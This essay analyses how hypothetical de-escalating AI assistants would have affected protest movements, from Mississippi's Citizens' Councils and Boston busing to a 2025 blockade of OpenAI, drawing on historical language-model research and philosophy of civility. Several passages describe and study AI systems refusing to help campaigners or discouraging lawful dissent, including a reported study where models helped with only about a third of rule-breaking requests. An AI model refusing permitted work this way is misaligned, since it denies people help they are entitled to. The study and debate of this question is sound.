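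In 1955, 53 black residents of Yazoo City, Mississippi, signed a petition for desegregated schools. The local White Citizens Council published their names in the newspaper. According to RallyPoint's *On July 11,1954, the first White Citizens Council organized in Indianola, Mississippi*, one man lost his customers, a wholesaler refused to sell him plumbing supplies, and his grocer told him that a loaf of bread would now cost a dollar. He moved to Detroit. Nearly all the signers withdrew their names, and the 200-member local branch of the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization, fell apart.

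A hostility reducer would have left the list of names alone, because it was accurate and polite. A rule-keeper would probably have helped to print it, and would have had little reason to object when shopkeepers turned customers away. A violence-only de-escalator would have had no violence to respond to. An agreement seeker that surveyed the town before and after would have found that disagreement over the schools had almost disappeared.

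White people's answers would have been misleading too. Reporters found that pressure from the Citizens' Council silenced local whites who wanted milder ways of preserving segregation, according to the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *The Citizens Council*. An AI looking for common ground among Mississippi's white residents would have found more agreement than existed.

Modern hate-detection software has the same weakness, which researchers have begun to measure. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, labeled 2,030 memes separately for rude tone and for intolerant content, such as stereotypes used to disqualify a group. They classed 37% as intolerant, and about one in six of those had a civil tone. Another 13% of the memes were rude but not intolerant.

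Models trained on a single "hateful" label missed many harmful memes. For one model, the share of harmful memes it missed was 74 percentage points higher than the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Adding the separate labels to the training cut that gap to 42 points. Researchers had assembled the memes to test hate detectors, so these proportions don't describe the internet as a whole. They probably also understate the problem with the Councils, whose members worked hard to seem respectable.

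Separate labels would have helped in 1955 only if the people applying them recognized support for segregation as intolerant. Many white Southerners would have called it an ordinary political opinion.

The Councils also complicate the case for disruption, because their main tactic was a kind of boycott. An AI that discouraged all economic pressure would have protected the 53 signers but weakened the Montgomery bus boycott that began in December 1955.

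Under a narrower rule, an AI could refuse to help anyone punish individuals for signing a petition, as the Council did. It could still help Montgomery's bus boycotters, who pressured a company to change how it treated its passengers, and it would not have to take a side on segregation.

### Restraining the mob

The Councils officially opposed violence, but according to the University of Mississippi Libraries' *Finding Aid for the Citizens’ Council Collection*, many members privately condoned the Klan's methods. In 1955 someone murdered the Reverend George Lee, who had been registering black voters in Belzoni, Mississippi, and the authorities never charged anyone.

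An AI that de-escalated only violence might have saved Lee. It would also have held back the troopers at Selma, which the table counts as a loss because film of their attack probably sped up the passage of the Voting Rights Act. The loss in Birmingham is less certain, because the boycott and the crowded jails were already hurting merchants before most Americans saw the dogs and fire hoses.

Both verdicts assume that the AI arrives on the day of the march. Most attacks on black Southerners happened off camera and won no sympathy from anyone who could help. They frightened people away from registering, organizing and testifying. If an AI had been preventing such attacks since 1900, black residents of Selma could have organized openly for decades before 1965. They would still have faced unfair literacy tests and employers who fired them, but they might have had much less need for a televised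 confrontation. Over that longer period, the AI's effect changes from a loss to a probable gain, though confidence in this judgment is low.

The worst case is an AI that prevents only the violence it can see. Police Chief Laurie Pritchett achieved roughly that in Albany, where police showed restraint in public while jailers and a sheriff beat people elsewhere. An AI watching the streets through cameras would have rated Albany highly. The movement would have lost the sympathy that public violence drew, while protesters would still have feared being beaten out of sight.

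The de-escalator can also go wrong by asking people to stay home, which is the easiest way to protect them. Robert Kennedy had good reason to fear for the Freedom Riders' lives when he asked for a cooling-off period. A true violence-only de-escalator would instead have tried to restrain the mob and get the absent police to act. But an AI rewarded simply for fewer injuries would soon learn that canceling the trip also reduces them, so the de-escalator's verdict for the Freedom Rides is unclear.

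None of this justifies withholding protection. The marchers chose to risk a beating, and a designer who let them be beaten for the pictures would be making that choice for them.

### An AI from today or an AI from the time?

A present-day assistant sent back to 1850 would know that slavery ended and that almost everyone now condemns it, so it would be unlikely to treat the slaveholder's view as one of two reasonable positions. In that respect it would side with the abolitionists, but we would learn little from its good behavior about how it handles questions people have not yet settled.

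A calming AI might still have hindered campaigners by refusing to help them break rules. Pattison and colleagues found that models helped most often when the body that made a rule had no right to make it. That situation resembles King's complaint that black Alabamians had no vote on the segregation laws. Even then, the models helped with only 32.9% of requests. They might have told a Freedom Rider that segregation was wrong and still declined to help with anything the local police had forbidden.

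An AI built in 1850 would have learned from that period's newspapers, sermons and court reports, and its makers would have hired literate citizens to rate its answers. If a family in Boston had asked how to hide someone who had escaped from slavery, it would probably have explained the Fugitive Slave Act and declined to help. It might have offered colonization, the resettlement of Black Americans abroad, as the balanced position, and it would probably not have counted whipping as violence.

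This second AI is the fairer comparison, because present systems also learn from the writing and ratings of their own time. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang et al., 2024) warns that such systems could reinforce the moral blind spots of the people who train them, which it calls value lock-in. The comparison holds even though people in the past disagreed. The training text would have included both Frederick Douglass's speeches and the slaveholders' replies, and the AI's makers would have decided which it learned to imitate.

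### Could researchers run the test?

*ProgressGym* is the closest existing attempt to simulate how AI affects moral change. Qiu and colleagues trained 18 historical language models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, on 38 gigabytes of text. The models stand in for the people of each century. In one of the project's tests, an AI learns the values of one century's people and then influences them in turn:

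1. The AI trains on the preferences of the current century's model.
2. The simulated people train on answers from the next century's model, which represents the ordinary course of history.
3. They also train on the AI's answers, which represents its influence.
4. The researchers compare the resulting values with those of the later centuries' models.

The design fits the worry about calming AI well, because an AI that holds people back should score badly. But the simulation moves a century at a time, while most of the losses in the table are delays of a few years or decades. It also has no strikes, marches or revolts, so it can't show what happens when an AI reduces conflict. The second step supplies moral change automatically, as if the passage of time caused it. King rejected that assumption when he said that time is neutral.

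The historical models are also less historical than their name suggests. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Meta's modern Llama 3 models on old texts. Asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model described what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more modern than medieval. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models had limited success in reflecting historical values. They add that new moral concepts, which seem to drive much moral progress, are hard to predict from earlier text.

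Telling a modern model to pretend it is from the past works even less well. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave expert readers four answers to each question and asked them to pick the one from a real text of 1905–1914.

| Source of the answer | Share of the time experts chose it |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| Small modern model with further training on period text | 30% |
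| Large modern model without that training | 10% |
| Small modern model without that training | 4% |

Further training helped a great deal, but the experts could still often tell the difference. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain the underlying problem by comparing a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. A modern model asked to mediate in Birmingham has likewise been trained on text that shows which side was later vindicated, and instructions to forget the outcome don't remove that knowledge.

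The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. The largest such model described so far is Talkie, trained on English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Talkie could play the mediator at Flint, since its training text should cover strikes and injunctions but not the sit-downs of 1936–37. However, some later documents got into that text. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the current one contains information about the United Nations. Such leaks would spoil a test about Flint in particular.

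Talkie's conversational training is a bigger problem. To teach it to hold a conversation, its makers used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, then had Claude, a modern AI, grade its answers. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* observes that this training makes Talkie sound like conversation in a late Victorian parlor. If such a model advised Garrison to moderate his tone, the advice might come from the etiquette manuals or from Claude's grading, and neither would show what people in 1831 thought of him.

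In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this by building their model's training answers almost entirely from the words of the original documents. But they took some sample conversations from House of Commons debates of the 1850s and 1860s, when every speaker was a man. The model's training text also runs to 1913, so it may include the result of the 1912 vote. A fair test of that row would need a model whose training text ends in 1911.

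Even with a perfect date limit, a historical model would still depend on who wrote the surviving text. When Res Obscura asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, they overwhelmingly described men, often in London and in professions such as medicine and journalism. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* raises the same concern about a model of 19th-century London, since elites wrote most of what survives. Laws in the American South kept most enslaved people from learning to write. A historical model asked to speak for them would mostly repeat what other people had written about them, so it could not fill the ten empty seats in the invented example.

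A limited version of the test is still worth running. Researchers could train a model on text that ends in 1830, give it each of the four objectives, ask it to edit *The Liberator* or draft a motion on slavery for the Commons, and compare its work with a modern model's. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers would have to check, including which texts the model learned from and whether later knowledge had leaked in. It also notes that no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its date. Talkie, a historical model, is smaller and less capable than current systems, so if it wrote a clumsy compromise, the cause might be its limited ability more than the period of its training text.

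Underwood and colleagues suggest another approach, training models with and without the works of a particular group of writers and measuring how the models' attitudes differ. To apply this to abolition, researchers could train one model on everything printed before 1850 and another on the same text after a hostility reducer had softened it. If the second model was more tolerant of slavery, that would be some evidence that the harsh language had carried moral information.

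Both experiments would help answer the first three questions of the test, which are about what the AI would have done. The fourth question is what the campaign would have lost. Answering it would still require historical evidence of how merchants, members of Parliament and car companies responded to pressure, because a language model can't lose sales or desegregate a lunch counter.

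## Does judging by the movements that won mislead us?

Abolition, women's suffrage, labor rights and civil rights are convenient tests for a calming AI because they won and most people now approve of them. A skeptic could object that choosing them settles the answer in advance. A list of admired winners will make conflict look useful and the people who tried to calm it look timid or foolish.

Studying only the movements that won can mislead people about whether disruption works. Suppose historians know of 100 campaigns, 80 disruptive and 20 calm.

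| | Won | Lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive campaigns | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| Calm campaigns | 8 | 12 | 40% |

Calm campaigns won at twice the rate of disruptive ones. But there were many more disruptive campaigns, so they made up two-thirds of the winners, and someone who looked only at the winners might credit disruption with their success.

Some of the best evidence on disruption doesn't come only from movements that won. Biggs and Andrews compared cities that had sit-ins with cities that had none, and Lyon and colleagues counted teacher strikes whether or not they won a raise. The histories of Nashville and Flint can show that disruption helped there, but not how often it helps.

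The Chartists in Britain had a good cause and tried petitions, strikes and violence, but their movement failed. From 1838 they demanded the vote for all men. Some of them attempted an armed rising in Wales, where soldiers killed about twenty of them. More than three million people signed the Chartists' petition of 1842, and that summer strikes spread across the industrial north, partly in support of the demand. Parliament conceded nothing, and most working men in the towns waited until 1867 for the vote.

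The list of winners also leaves out disruption for bad causes. In the 1870s, armed white groups in the American South broke up political meetings and killed black voters and officials. They helped overthrow the state governments that black men had helped elect after the Civil War, and most black Southerners then lost the vote until the 1960s. An AI that had prevented this violence might have protected rights that the civil rights movement later had to win again.

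### Boston's school boycotts

On June 21, 1974, federal judge W. Arthur Garrity ruled that Boston's entire school system was unconstitutionally segregated. The Militant's *‘Battle of Boston’ 50 years ago helped change US class struggle* (2025) says that a new system, with some busing of pupils between neighborhoods, was to start that September. White opponents formed Restore Our Alienated Rights (ROAR), led by Louise Day Hicks, a politician from South Boston.

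ROAR borrowed its methods from people most of its members opposed. Revolutionary Spaces, a Boston history organization, lists marches, school boycotts, alternative schools, prayer vigils, sit-ins and "sleep-ins" among the busing opponents' tactics. Black Bostonians had used several of these first. Nearly half of the city's Black high school students had once stayed out of class and attended Freedom Schools instead, according to the Zinn Education Project's *The Boston ‘busing crisis’ was never about busing*. AAIHS's *Black Student Power in Boston* also describes walkouts and sit-ins, and calls the lawsuit that led to Garrity's ruling a last resort after decades of activism.

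The white resistance was also violent. When schools opened in September, crowds attacked buses carrying black pupils. *The Militant*, a socialist newspaper, quotes a report that flying glass injured nine black students and a bus monitor. A mob also surrounded a school with black students inside. According to the online exhibit *How did people ROAR?*, Hicks asked the crowd to let them leave in peace, but the crowd refused, and police took the students out the back.

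ROAR did not stop desegregation, and *ROAR*, another part of the exhibit, reports that the group broke up within two years. But one threat of disruption seems to have worked. Mothers in East Boston warned Garrity that if he bused their children elsewhere, they would block the tunnel linking the neighborhood to downtown. UMass Boston reports that he decided not to test them and bused other students into their school. The mothers won by using the same kind of pressure that desegregated lunch counters, and other people's children were bused instead of theirs.

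A calming AI looks much better in Boston than in Birmingham. A rule-keeper that would have told the Nashville students to leave the lunch counter would also have refused to help anyone defy Garrity's school desegregation order. A violence-only de-escalator would have protected the buses. An agreement seeker might have done worse, because the easiest way to get agreement is to give the most to whoever makes the most credible threat.

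A hostility reducer would have removed the slurs from ROAR's chants but might have missed its most effective language. Opponents called desegregation "forced busing", a loaded phrase that UMass Boston notes became commonly accepted. Years earlier, the city's School Committee had ended a meeting with the NAACP because the black delegates said "de facto segregation". That phrase was mild, even too kind to the committee, since it describes segregation that no official intended, and Garrity later found that the committee had deliberately maintained segregation.

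The judgment that seems obvious now was less obvious to many people living in Boston at the time. Not everyone who opposed the plan was defending segregation. In *Boston Against Busing*, the historian Ronald Formisano found class resentment mixed with racism, because working-class neighborhoods had to take part and wealthier suburbs did not. Some black parents cared more about better schools than about racial balance. According to a second page from UMass Boston, some people saw Hicks as a champion of working-class whites, while others saw her as another Bull Connor.

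### The blockade of OpenAI

Today's protests are just as difficult to judge, and we don't yet know how they will turn out. On February 22, 2025, members of StopAI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing advanced AI, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, police cited them and cut the chain.

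One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at a city college for forty years. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned a necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The lawyer also subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us".

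In June 2026 the jury convicted her on four misdemeanor counts, including trespassing and unlawful assembly, although the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified for her. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed on free-speech grounds the count of interfering with a business. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which meant serving seven, and ordered her to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on August 14, at age 69. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* describes her as apparently the first person jailed for protesting the development of AI.

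The prosecution saw this as an ordinary case about conduct. The protesters could have delivered the same message from the sidewalk, and the district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) reports that, a week after Kaufmyn went to jail, other protesters in San Francisco received 30 days for blocking the bridge to protest the war in Gaza. Their convictions included false imprisonment, and they could serve half the time in a work program. This suggests that the city's courts were not singling out opponents of AI.

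Her supporters put the danger from AI first. Holdo's *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026) argues that her case raises questions about citizens' responsibilities as well as their rights. It quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who complained that a 69-year-old woman was going to jail for a nonviolent protest while the executives who say their products may cause human extinction were not. Khan's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (2026), a statement for a human rights group, condemned the imprisonment. On this reading, the request to move to the sidewalk would have put her protest where OpenAI could ignore it.

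Some people who take the danger seriously still object to blockades. A critic in the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argues that scientists have reached no consensus on AI risk like the one on climate change, so blocking an office only makes activists look like caricatures of doomsayers. The critic compares such a blockade to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century. People would almost certainly have ignored a protester who warned about carbon emissions in 1850, even though the warning would have been right.

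Kaufmyn could therefore be right about the danger and wrong about the blockade, or the reverse. The group has drawn little support so far, with about 20 people at its press conferences. But other protesters have used similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August.

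Violence by others may also affect how people see her protest. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026, which brought scrutiny to groups that protest against AI. The previous December, a StopAI member disappeared after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. Neither event shows that a peaceful sit-in leads to violence, but officials in 1963 also had to decide how much the risk of violence by some people should count against a protest by others.

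If Kaufmyn had asked an assistant for help, a rule-keeper would have refused to plan the chain and lock but would have helped with signs for the sidewalk. An agreement seeker would probably have suggested protesting on the sidewalk. A violence-only de-escalator would not have intervened. A hostility reducer would have had nothing to change about people sitting quietly, though it might have edited her statement from jail that the technology executives "don't care about us".

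Nobody yet knows whether these responses would have hindered a valuable reform or prevented a foolish protest. Holdo writes that some people already expect her name to appear in future history exams, but an assistant in 2026 cannot know how future historians will judge her. If the assistant were ChatGPT, the company she wanted to blockade would also have set its rules.

### Should disruption be open to every cause?

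One response to this uncertainty is fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be mistaken. John Stuart Mill used it in *On Liberty* (1859) to defend free speech. He argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false are assuming that they can't be wrong. The argument can be extended from speech to disruption:

1. Majorities have often condemned protests that later generations admired, as most Americans did with the Freedom Rides.
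2. People today have no reliable way to tell which of the protests they condemn will turn out the same way.
3. If officials or AI developers allow disruption only for good causes, their own mistakes will decide which causes count as good.
4. So they should leave channels for disruption open to every cause.

But leaving the channels open also harms people, such as the children on the buses in Boston. Let *p* be the share of disruptive campaigns whose cause is right. Let *B* be the average benefit when open channels help such a campaign, and *H* the average harm when they help a bad one. If open channels help both kinds equally often, they do more good than harm only when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. If *B* and *H* are equal, more than half of the campaigns must be right. If helping a bad campaign does three times as much harm as helping a good one does good, more than three-quarters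 must be right.

A fallibilist who says people can't tell which causes are right can't also assume that most causes are right. So ignorance alone doesn't justify open channels, and the fallibilist also needs a reason to think that open channels favor better causes.

Anderson's account of power gives one reason to think protest helps good causes more than bad ones. If powerful people tend to confuse their interests with what is right, they will most often suppress protest by people who have no other way to be heard. ROAR's leaders, by contrast, had long held power in Boston's city government and on its School Committee. Attention may also help good causes more, because a just complaint can withstand scrutiny. But the white violence of the 1870s succeeded for generations even though many Americans knew about it.

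A better reason is that open channels let people correct mistakes. The American campaign against alcohol included women who prayed in saloons until the owners closed them, and Carry Nation, who smashed bars with a hatchet. The campaign won a constitutional ban in 1919, although lobbying and elections probably did more than smashing bars. Voters came to regret the ban, and the country repealed it in 1933. The white supremacists of the 1870s also won, but they took away the votes and safety their victims needed to reverse the result.

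This difference suggests a limit that applies regardless of who has the better cause. Everyone should be free to use disruption unless it shuts other people out of public life through violence, threats or retaliation. Under this rule, ROAR could march, boycott and hold vigils, but its supporters could not stone buses or trap students in a school. The rule would also allow the Montgomery bus boycott and forbid the Citizens' Council from ruining people for signing a petition.

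Congress drew a comparable line for abortion clinics. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, police arrested tens of thousands of Operation Rescue members, who blockaded clinics and compared themselves to the civil rights movement. A 1994 law made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from obtaining or providing reproductive health care. The law also protects worshippers at churches and other religious sites. It restricts particular acts, and people can still demonstrate outside, though opponents of abortion can fairly reply that it takes away a tactic they thought was saving lives.

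A channel can be open under this limit and still carry penalties. The East Boston mothers could threaten to block a tunnel, because that inconveniences strangers but doesn't take away anyone's vote, though they would face the ordinary penalties. The same would be true of StopAI's blockade, and Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Much of the disagreement between the district attorney and Holdo is about how heavy those consequences should be.

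Letting each group decide for itself is also a problem. In the online discussion *Alistair's shortform*, a commenter applies the "unilateralist's curse" to a blockade of OpenAI. If many people consider the same risky act and any one of them can do it alone, the person who most overestimates its value will probably go first. Tactics that need large numbers are less vulnerable, because hundreds of people have to agree before they can fill every lunch counter in a city. But large groups can also be wrong, as ROAR's rallies showed.

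Fallibilism matters more for a widely used AI than for a single human adviser. A campaigner who gets bad advice from one minister can ask another, but when millions of people consult the same model, it may discourage the same kind of dissent among all of them.

### What civility is for

Philosophers who disagree about civility disagree partly about how much it demands. Teresa Bejan's *Mere Civility* (2017) defends a minimal version, which she finds in Roger Williams, the founder of Rhode Island. Williams thought most of his neighbors were damned and told them so, but he insisted on living with them and continuing to argue. Civility in this sense means the few courtesies that keep people talking to each other, and it allows contempt for each other's beliefs. It would permit most of Douglass's speech. Even this standard can be hard to limit, though, since Williams also wanted magistrates to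 punish Quakers for some of their rudeness.

In "The Virtue of Civility" (2000), Cheshire Calhoun argues that civility communicates respect, tolerance and consideration, and that people can communicate these only through signs that others recognize. Someone who hides their bigotry and treats everyone politely may be a bad person without being uncivil. Even insincere manners are worth valuing, because members of a despised group may prefer strangers who hide their contempt to strangers who express it.

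Calhoun recognizes that the shared rules may be unjust, and thinks people should change them rather than care less about civility. But Mamo (2026), in *A Tale of Two Civilities*, finds it unclear whether people can contest such rules while obeying them. A black student who sat at a whites-only lunch counter was asking for a new rule by breaking the old one, which is the rule an AI would have learned if it had learned civility from the text of 1960.

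Martha Nussbaum's *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) argues against anger itself. She says that anger usually includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that such suffering rarely repairs the injury. She makes an exception for "Transition-Anger", outrage that turns at once to preventing the wrong from happening again. King is one of her models. In her view, his nonviolence required a change of feeling as well as restraint. A mediator that followed Nussbaum would help a campaigner turn "they should suffer for this" into a demand that someone could meet, rather than tell the campaigner to be quiet.

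Amia Srinivasan replies in "The Aptness of Anger" (2018) that anger can be the right response to an injustice even if it makes matters worse. Telling victims to calm down for their own good may be sound advice, but it makes them choose between responding truthfully and improving their lives. She calls having to make this choice a further injustice. Her argument isn't meant to show that anger works, but it identifies a harm that an AI would miss if it measured only whether a softened message persuaded more people.

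Iris Marion Young's "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001) raises another difficulty through an argument between an activist and a believer in reasoned discussion. The activist distrusts meetings with powerful people because those people have usually chosen the participants and ruled out the larger changes beforehand. Even if everyone can attend, the participants may all share assumptions that favor existing arrangements. Young herself thinks a democracy needs both protest and discussion. The activist's complaint applies more to an AI that seeks agreement than to one that reduces hostility, since a meeting can be unfair even when everyone is civil.

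Linda Zerilli points out in "Against Civility" (2014) that people often called women uncivil just for speaking in public about politics. If the charge depends on who is speaking, a woman can't avoid it by choosing gentler words. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that the reasons people give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help others in danger, can also require breaking it. She defends some disobedience that is secret, evasive or offensive, which King's rule that lawbreaking be open and loving would exclude. Hiding people who had escaped from slavery strongly supports her view, because hosts who announced it would have given those people away.

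Holdo draws on Hayward's argument that disruption confronts people with wrongs they prefer to ignore. This is a reason to expect some disruption to be useful, but it doesn't establish a duty. White parents in Boston also believed the city was ignoring them, so someone deciding whether to disrupt still needs to ask whether the complaint is just.

Mamo's history shows how civility can be used to contain dissent. In trials around 1970, radical lawyers and defendants used courtrooms to argue that the legal system was unjust. Chief Justice Warren Burger responded in a 1971 speech by calling good manners the "lubricants that prevent lawsuits from turning into combat". Mamo argues that Burger and his allies treated a political challenge as a lapse in manners, so they did not have to address its substance.

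After the trial of eight leaders of protests at the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, the judge cited 175 incidents of contempt by the defendants and two of their lawyers. The legal scholar Harry Kalven found that nearly all came from a few moments, most notably when the defense protested the judge's order to bind and gag Bobby Seale, a Black Panther leader. Only 13 citations survived a retrial. Someone who only counted outbursts would have thought the defense was constantly disrupting the trial, and would have missed what provoked the outbursts.

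Burger had a legitimate concern as well, since a trial can't be fair if people shout over the witnesses. Mamo leaves open whether the radicals' tactics worked, so his history is better evidence of the civility campaign's purpose than of what it prevented. Judge Garrity, who joined the campaign, warned in 1975 that defying courtroom rules threatened the law. He was then enforcing a desegregation order against people who had attacked school buses, and black pupils had good reason to want the public to respect his court.

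### Is an online insult like a sit-in?

Most current tools for reducing hostility work on online comments, not at sit-ins or on picket lines. Mamo makes a useful distinction between two kinds of incivility among lawyers. Radical lawyers deliberately broke courtroom manners to make a point, while other lawyers became ruder in the same decade because they were competing for clients and toughness helped attract them. There was one lawyer for every 700 Americans in 1960 and one for every 410 in 1980.

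Much online hostility looks more like self-promotion. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) found that Twitter users whose outrage received more likes and shares expressed more outrage later. Bor and Petersen (2022) surveyed Americans and Danes and found that people who were hostile in online political discussions tended to be hostile offline too, and that one motive was a desire for status.

| | Nashville sit-in, 1960 | Douglass's speech, 1852 | Typical online insult |
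|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Stores that refused service | A nation that allowed slavery | Another user |
| Demand | Serve everyone | End slavery | Usually none |
| Risk to the person acting | Beating and jail | Attack by a mob | Little, if anonymous |
| Who can end it | The stores, by changing their rule | The country, by changing its laws | Nobody in particular |

The historical case for disruption therefore gives little support to ordinary online abuse. An insulted user has no unjust rule to repeal, and the insult puts no pressure on anyone who could change a policy. In Nashville, the insults came from the students' attackers. Mamo adds that deliberate rudeness signals that something is serious only if people are usually polite. A rude post does not stand out on a forum where everyone is rude.

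The case for harsh accusation carries over better. Douglass and Garrison used words rather than blockades, and an angry post that names a company and describes what it did to its workers is fairly close to what they wrote. Many of the public accusations of sexual abuse that women made online in 2017 under #MeToo are also fairly close, and they cost some powerful men their jobs. But a false accusation could ruin someone before any hearing.

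A moderator could separate many of these cases by asking whether a post attacks another user or accuses someone with power of a specific wrong. That won't always be easy, because campaigners sometimes swear, as Ola Mae Quarterman did when she resisted segregation on the Albany bus with the words "damn twenty cents".
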